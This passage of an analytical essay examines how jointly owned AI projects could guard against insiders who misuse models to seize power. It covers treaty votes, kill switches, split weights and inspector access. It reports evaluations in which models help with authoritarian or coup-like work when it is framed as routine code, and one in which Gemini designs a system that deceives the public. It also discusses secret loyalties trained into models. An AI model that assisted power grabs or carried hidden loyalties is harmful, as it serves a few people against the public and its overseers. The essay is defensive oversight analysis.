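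The models refused 13.8% of requests for help taking power from an individual and 41.3% of requests for help taking it from a whole society. They gave at least some help with more than half of the requests in the second group. Not all of these requests described crimes, since they named no methods and the same question could lead to an election campaign or a coup. But a plotter could get useful advice from many of these models by asking for it.

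Martorell and colleagues also found small biases that could bother an international group of owners. The odds that a model would refuse a power grab were about 16% lower when the United States would lose power than when it would gain it. American and Chinese models both showed this tendency. The odds of refusal also roughly doubled when an AI agent made the request.

How a user presents a request can matter more than who the user is. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026) tested five leading models on 138 scenarios inspired by authoritarian governments. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted all the direct requests, while xAI's Grok complied with half and the Chinese model DeepSeek with nearly 80%. When the same kind of work was presented as a routine code change, all five models helped almost every time, even though the surrounding code made the program's authoritarian purpose plain.

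Hall's scenarios included abuses by companies as well as governments. In one, Google's Gemini helped design a system that would give honest answers to executives and slanted ones to everyone else.

Newer models may do better. According to Free Systems, the newsletter in which Hall published the test, Anthropic has adopted it to train and evaluate its models, and the company's later model Opus 4.8 scored better on it. But a score becomes weaker evidence once a company trains on the test, so the newsletter proposes keeping future scenarios secret.

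None of these scores measures what a chief executive could do. Hall points out that if the head of an AI company can change the model at will, a test of the public version won't reveal it. Companies also keep versions with few safeguards to use in their own research. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use such versions, logging every use, or not making them at all. A model that refuses to help with a coup is a useful obstacle to an ordinary employee, but it can stop a chief executive only if he can't get another version.

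### The access co-owners would need

The successful audits relied on material that shareholders don't normally see, and state evaluators don't always get it either. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models for the British government's AI Security Institute and saw the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. Co-owners would do well to write their inspectors' access into the founding treaty, because otherwise it will depend on what the managers are willing to show.

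| Access for inspectors | What they could check |
|---|---|
| Weights and the model's full reasoning | Whether the model treats one person or government differently |
| Training data and the code that produced them | Whether someone added suspicious examples |
| History of changes to the training code | Who changed it, and who approved the change |
| Records of how the project used its chips | Whether anyone ran undeclared training |
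| Records of who used unrestricted models | Whether executives kept capabilities for themselves |

Forethought recommends giving independent auditors most of this access, along with a simple way to confirm that nobody has altered a model after training. The project computes a fingerprint of the finished weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors who keep their own copy of the fingerprint can check that the model in use is the one they tested. They would still need the chip records to look for models the director never declared, because a fingerprint can only be used to check the model it was computed from.

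The rules would have to bind the director as well as the staff. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends "zero-trust" control of the training systems, under which nobody, explicitly including executives, gets access merely because of rank. This might mean that two people from different teams have to approve each change. The inspectors should also get their testing tools from outside the project, since a plotter who controlled the project's own monitoring software could alter that too.

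This kind of access creates the same conflict between secrecy and oversight that the enrichment consortia faced, and every additional inspector is another potential insider. Forethought accepts that sharing dangerous capabilities more widely can increase the risk of theft, but strongly advises against leaving them with one person or group. The owners could reduce the risk by having inspectors from different countries work in pairs, run their tests on the project's own machines, and take away only the results.

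Finally, the inspectors need a way to act on what they find. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the research paper behind the agenda, argues that governance and public scrutiny can deal with a known loyalty, but that a hidden one requires technical means of detection. Once inspectors had found one, the owners could vote to dismiss the director. But he might copy the weights or delete the records before they met, so the inspectorate would need the power to suspend his access without waiting for them.

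## Published designs for jointly owned AI projects

Four published designs for shared AI projects are detailed enough to compare. None expressly gives inspectors the power to suspend a director's access, and all four focus much more on governments than on the people who would run the machines.

The most detailed proposal is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), where the philosopher Will MacAskill calls for an organisation modelled on Intelsat to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, tentatively prefers companies whose shares anyone in the world could buy. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership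 of countries other than the United States and China. A fourth design is already law in the European Union, where the Council's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) provides for AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI models.

| Design | Who owns it | Who operates it | Who can stop the machines | Who can use the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
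| "Intelsat for AGI" | Governments, with some equity for companies | AI companies under contract | The founding governments, through kill switches | The contractor during development; unlocking a stored copy takes six of nine founders |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide, including governments | The company | The company, the host government and perhaps a group of foreign governments | The company |
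| The Blueprint | Partner countries, in unspecified shares | Appointed leaders | Unspecified | Unspecified, though members would have access to the models |
| EU gigafactories | A consortium, mostly of companies | The consortium | The consortium, or the authorities under ordinary law | The customers who train the models |

### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill proposes nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could buy in later.

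Members would agree not to train any model using more than 10^27 computing operations unless the project approved it. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
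| Countries in good standing, which do no unapproved frontier training and do not attack members | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. MacAskill accepts this because he doubts that the United States would join on worse terms. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

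If all the equity carried votes, the founders together would have 67%, just over the 66.7% required, so a single dissenting founder would probably leave them short. The United States could instead get the 14.7 points it lacks from countries that bought equity later, but it would still need five other founders to agree.

Companies can buy equity but get no votes. If thresholds count only voting equity, every share a company buys raises the American percentage of that equity.

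| Equity without votes | Equity with votes | American share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% |
| Half of the 23% for sale | 88.5 | 58.8% |
| 22 points of the 23% | 78 | 66.7% |
| The whole 23% | 77 | 67.5% |
| The 23% and the 10% for countries in good standing | 67 | 77.6% |

The United States might begin with 67.5% of the votes, because the project would sell the 23% on offer in stages and unsold equity, like equity sold to companies, presumably has no votes. It would then lose its two-thirds majority only when other countries bought in. Once all 23% was sold, the United States would have two thirds by itself only if companies had bought almost all of it.

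The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix favours the United States more than the main proposal does. It allots votes in proportion to equity, gives companies no votes, and requires two thirds of the "vote share" for major decisions. It also omits the requirement that six founders agree. "Vote share" most naturally excludes equity without votes, so the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty, whenever less than 78% of the equity carried votes.

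The omission may be an oversight, since MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. If the founders' test were restored, the United States could not pass a major decision with the support of only the four English-speaking partners. It would also need at least one of the four chip countries. Any four of the smaller founders could block a major decision, but they could never pass one against American opposition. Comsat's partners were in the same position in the early Intelsat.

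The list of major decisions matters more for restraining insiders than the percentages do. The draft treaty's list includes the choice of contractor, the release of a model or its weights, and the membership of the project, but not appointing inspectors, reading the contractor's records or removing its executives. Those would apparently be ordinary decisions, so the eight smaller founders could not insist on any of them.

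Two clauses in the draft could help. Under the first, the members would limit what values the contractor gives the AI, for example by barring loyalty to any single country or person. This would forbid a secret loyalty but would not require anyone to test for one. The second would require development to follow a responsible scaling policy, which sets the safeguards a developer needs before it makes its models more capable. The policy would need two thirds of the votes, so unless the United States already held that share, the other founders could try to add rules on internal access.

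MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that it could slow down or pause at dangerous moments without being overtaken. The monopoly would also leave the project's insiders without a rival, and he lists concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks compared with regulated private companies. In a note to Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he writes that he has become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what its developers intend.

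The treaty would be interim, and its members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Comsat lost its role at Intelsat through a similar clause. But five years would be a long wait if the contractor's leaders already had AGI.

### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill's main safeguards guard against the possibility that the United States might seize the data centres once AGI exists. He would put half of the computing power in other founding countries, give the leaders of all the founders access to kill switches, and divide the encrypted weights among them. Of these measures, the draft treaty covers only the location of the computing power.

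He does not specify how many governments would have to agree for a kill switch to work. Bostrom describes a mechanism that could settle this, in which each of several countries holds a cryptographic key and uses it to send signed messages to the data centres at regular intervals. The machines keep running only while enough messages arrive.

In a project with nine countries, if the data centres need messages from all nine to keep running, any one government can stop them by staying silent. If they need seven messages, stopping them takes three governments, and if they need four, it takes six. Bostrom suggests a rule under which any two thirds of the countries could halt the data centres but no country could do so alone.

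If the machines shut down whenever messages stop arriving, a host government could not keep them running by cutting the cables, as it could if they waited for a shutdown command. Its best option would be to tamper with whatever checks the messages. It would have the building, the engineers and plenty of time, so the check would need to be inside the chips, and the other countries would have to trust the company that designed the chips.

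MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse to have such switches on its soil. A milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy them if it thought others were breaking the agreement. If each founder owned the chips on its own territory, the other eight could destroy at most half of the project's computing power, and the United States would keep the rest, which should be ample for running a finished model. The threat is also less believable, because a government that carried it out would lose its own investment.

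How well a kill switch protects against insiders depends on the information available to the governments that control it. Suppose an engineer tells the Dutch government that the contractor's chief executive is training a secret loyalty into the next model. If six governments must agree to a shutdown, the Dutch have to persuade five others, perhaps on the word of one employee. If any one government can order a shutdown, the Dutch can act at once, but another government could use the same power to press for a bigger share of the profits. One compromise would let any founder stop the machines for two days and require more founders to agree to extend the shutdown.

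MacAskill suggests splitting the weights with Shamir's Secret Sharing, which divides a secret so that a chosen number of holders can recover it but any smaller group learns nothing about it. In practice, the project would encrypt the weights and split the key, which is far shorter than the weights.

In the simplest case, there are three holders, and any two can recover the secret. If the secret is 7, the method can use a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 3 at each step. The holders receive its heights at steps one, two and three, which are 10, 13 and 16. A holder who knows only the height at step one could draw a line from that point to any number on the axis, but two holders can draw the actual line and trace it back to 7. To let any six of nine holders recover the secret, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Practical versions use a form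 of arithmetic in which five points reveal nothing about the secret.

This would protect the weights well against a host government that seized a data centre after it had shut down. Despite its 52% of the votes, the United States would have only one of the nine shares of the key and would need five more. It would have a much better chance if it seized a data centre that was still running, because chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them, and American engineers could try to copy them from memory. The other founders would have to stop the machines first and then withhold their shares of the key, so the two safeguards are much stronger together than separately.

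Split weights would do little to restrain the contractor's staff. A large training run lasts for weeks or months, and the weights change throughout it while staff repair faults, save backups and test unfinished versions. Six founders would have to unlock the model at the start, but after that the staff would have usable weights. They could train a secret loyalty into the model or ask it for help with a plot without needing anyone's share of the key.

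The project could still make copying harder. Some chips can keep the weights encrypted everywhere except in their own protected memory, so staff can use the model without handling a readable copy of the weights. The project could also limit how fast data leaves the building. If the weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and the connection allowed one gigabyte an hour, a thief would need about six weeks to send them out. However, a director with the authority to raise the limit could get around it within hours.

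### Open global investment

Bostrom would leave AI development to one or more companies and open their ownership to investors worldwide. In his fullest example, a listed American company called AGI Corp sells shares to private investors and governments everywhere, including America's rivals, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The American government regulates the company but promises not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

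Bostrom illustrates voting power with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the company had 999,000 shares of the lowest class and 1,000 of the highest, the owners of the highest class would have 0.1% of the shares and just over half of the votes. Bostrom would like votes as well as profits to be widely distributed, and stresses that the numbers are only examples. But he also suggests giving the most powerful shares to founders, which would give them the kind of control that Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta.

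Bostrom relies mainly on the self-interest of rich and well-connected investors to protect AGI Corp from seizure by the host government. Mining companies in unstable countries sometimes bring in prominent local families as investors, because those families will then resist a seizure. American politicians and business leaders who owned shares in AGI Corp would have the same motive. Foreign governments could also hold keys to the data centres, and the company could keep some data centres and intellectual property abroad.

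This would probably deter a government that wanted the company's money, but it might not deter a president who wanted to use its models, since he could leave the shareholders their profits. Bostrom himself points out that the American government has a lot of control over arms manufacturers through its purchases, security clearances and power to have its orders filled first, though it typically owns no shares in them.

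In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that it did not address the possibility that a company would use its own AI to try to take over the world. Bostrom replied that the host government could take precautions, such as watching AI companies closely, and that people in a government laboratory might attempt the same thing. He also argued that his model allows two vetoes, since a company can decline to build or release a dangerous system and the government can forbid it to, while a government-run project has only one.

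Two vetoes help when both sides have to agree openly, as in the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, but not against a chief executive who acts in secret. The rest of the reply amounts to a case for government inspection of the company, which is sensible, but then the protection comes from inspection rather than share ownership.

Another reader worried about executives who use a company for their own ends. Bostrom answered that officials, university heads and charity executives also use their institutions this way, and that critics would need a reason to think the problem was worse in companies. One reason is that nobody can outvote the chief executives of Meta and SpaceX, whereas the head of a government laboratory normally has a superior who can dismiss him.

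Spreading shares around the world could make this worse, because it would produce the scattered owners that Berle and Means described. Large investors might provide some oversight, since three asset managers already control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 leading listed companies. But they would be investing for profit across the whole market, and are unlikely to check who is using an unreleased model.

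Bostrom argues that his model would be quicker to set up than a new Intelsat, would cost governments less, and would rest on property law that courts have tested for centuries. The two designs differ less on insiders, because the same few American companies, with the same executives in charge, would probably develop the AI under either one.

### The Blueprint for a partnership without the superpowers

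Abecassis and colleagues fear instead that most countries will come to depend on American or Chinese AI. They estimated in November 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They want "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and resources but too little to compete alone, to pool their chips, researchers and data.

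The project would be expensive, but a group could afford it. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading cluster would cost about $3 billion to build in 2025 and $20.6 billion in 2028. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, and the founders would decide whether to license its models, run them centrally or release them openly.

The paper proposes no voting rule, no power to shut the machines down and no arrangement for keeping the weights. These omissions are understandable in a memo that is meant to persuade governments the project is possible and deliberately leaves such choices to the founders. But without these details, nobody can yet judge how the partnership would cope if a host seized a core facility. Having several facilities in different countries would help, provided each had a recent copy of the weights. A government outside the partnership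 would also have leverage, since the plan assumes continued access to chips that American companies sell.

The paper is more definite about the operator's leaders. It recommends combining the member states' oversight with "operational autonomy for appointed leadership" to avoid the slow search for consensus that hampered some earlier collaborations. The concern is reasonable, because a project that fell far behind would be of little use to its members. But a director with operational autonomy would choose the staff, approve training runs and decide what the member states were told. The founders would need to keep some matters, such as access records and the appointment of inspectors, outside the director's control.

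One advantage of the Blueprint over MacAskill's plan is that it would add a competitor to the industry instead of replacing the existing ones, so its insiders would still have rivals.

### Who owns the EU's gigafactories

Governments had to agree on binding rules and find the money for Europe's gigafactories. A consortium builds and operates each site. The EU contributes up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, the participating countries contribute at least as much as the EU, and the consortium pays for everything else, including the running costs. For equipment that cost €3 billion, the EU would contribute at most €510 million.

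The regulation allowed the EU either to pay towards the equipment and own the corresponding part for at least five years, or to promise to buy computing time of the same value. The call for bids uses the second option, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The public authorities will therefore be customers and own none of the machines.

The European authorities are in one respect better placed than Iran was at Eurodif. Iran paid in advance, but they will pay once the machines are running, so they can still withhold the money. However, customers seldom see how a supplier manages its staff.

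Each gigafactory will have a public governance body, made up of the European Commission and the countries that help fund the site. The consortium needs this body's approval before changing the site's ultimate ownership or control, moving critical assets out of the EU, changing the site's strategic purpose, or giving access to foreign entities that might raise security concerns. The regulation otherwise protects the consortium's "management and operational autonomy".

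These rules would give the other public funders grounds to object if a host country nationalised the site, and the Court of Justice of the European Union would have jurisdiction over disputes under the hosting agreement. The host could still be hard to outvote. The governing board of the EU's supercomputing body needs 75% of all votes to make decisions about a site's public governance body, and countries vote in proportion to the money they have promised. If the Commission has half the votes, as it does in choosing consortia, a host that was the only contributing country would have the other half, so neither could reach 75% alone.

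The protection against the operator's own leaders is weaker. By 31 January each year, the company that hosts the site must submit an audit report and data on how people used the EU's computing time. The requirement does not cover time that the consortium sells or uses itself, which could be most of the total. If an executive ran a secret training job on the consortium's share, it would not appear in those data.

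Some large customers may be even harder to supervise. Open Future found that the call allows global cloud companies to serve as anchor customers and keep operational autonomy over the capacity they use. Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* adds that foreign technology companies may also join a consortium if they meet conditions on EU control and security. These conditions concern the nationality of the people in charge, which is very little help in predicting whether they would misuse their access.

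EuroHPC JU invited bids for AI gigafactories on 30 July (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Eighteen EU countries had signed the joint purchasing agreement, Agence Europe reported. In October the deadline moved from 12 November to 3 December because no offers had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). One group of bidders has since come forward, made up of Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). All five are companies, so if they won, the ownership would resemble a private data centre's much more than Urenco's.

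The EU could still add rules on insiders. Every winning consortium must sign a hosting agreement that provides for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the EU, and the Commission could use that clause to demand access records for the whole machine. It would have more bargaining power before signing than afterwards, as E.ON and RWE's refusal at Urenco showed. But the call at first attracted no bids, so the Commission is in a weak position to make demands.

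### Provisions that would reach insiders

Any of the four designs could include rules for the people with working access. The five rules below do not depend on who owns the project.

| Provision | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several people must approve sensitive acts, such as copying weights or changing training code | Slower work | The director may choose the approvers or put pressure on them |
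| Inspectors work permanently on site and keep their own copies of the access records | Salaries, and more people who could leak secrets | They may grow friendly with the operator or hope for a job there |
| Independent auditors test each important model for secret loyalties | Scarce experts, computing time and later releases | A skilled plotter's model may pass |
| Staff can safely report misconduct to someone outside the project | Time spent on mistaken or malicious reports | Somebody has to notice the misconduct |
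| Misusing access to gain power is a crime for which individuals go to prison | New laws in every member country | Punishment comes too late if the plot succeeds |

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Bostrom puts the cost of complying with stock-market rules at around $100 million a year for a company worth hundreds of billions. The same annual budget for an inspectorate would be about 0.5% of the price Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading cluster in 2028. Delay and secrecy are more serious concerns, and operators will complain about both with some justification.

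Requiring several approvals works if the approvers are independent. If three people must approve, each has a one in ten chance of going along with a plot, and they decide separately, the chance that all three go along is one in a thousand. If the director picked three loyal friends, it could be close to certain that all three would go along. The approvers should therefore come from different teams and preferably different countries, and the director should have no say in their pay or promotion.

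The list of acts that need approval also has to be short. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 AI agents made one request a day and three people had to approve each request, staff would give about 90,000 approvals a day and would soon stop reading the requests.

Resident inspectors have a precedent in the American arms industry, where officials work inside contractors' factories to monitor production and quality. Bostrom suggests that a government could place representatives in an AI company in the same way, or set up a board to monitor it continuously. He notes that arms manufacturers protect themselves by hiring former officials. To limit this, a treaty could forbid inspectors to work for the operator for some years after they leave.

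American officials in an American company would answer only to the host government, so they would do little for the other owners if the president and the chief executive were working together. In MacAskill's project, inspectors should come from several founders, and the treaty should make their appointment a major decision. It could also let any three founders order an inspection. Releasing a model can't be undone, so a high voting threshold makes sense there, but an inspection does much less harm, so a minority should be able to start one. The operator would reasonably worry, though, that some members were using inspections to copy its methods.

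Protected reporting is the easiest of the five provisions to adopt, and California already requires a version of it. An international project would need to go further, because an employee who suspects both the director and the host government has nobody safe to tell in the host country. The treaty could let employees report to any member's inspectors and give them a right to move to that member's country. It would also have to exempt these reports from secrecy laws, or an engineer who exposed a plot could go to prison for revealing how the model works.

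Criminal liability has a similar problem, because the host's prosecutors might refuse to act. Members of an AI project could make their laws apply to their own nationals abroad, as Britain does with its ban on disclosing enrichment technology. A Dutch engineer who helped with a plot in Texas could then face trial in the Netherlands, if the Dutch could take him into custody. The founders would also need to limit the diplomatic protections that staff of international organisations often have. Bostrom raises these protections as an obstacle to catching spies in an international project, and they could also protect a director from prosecution.
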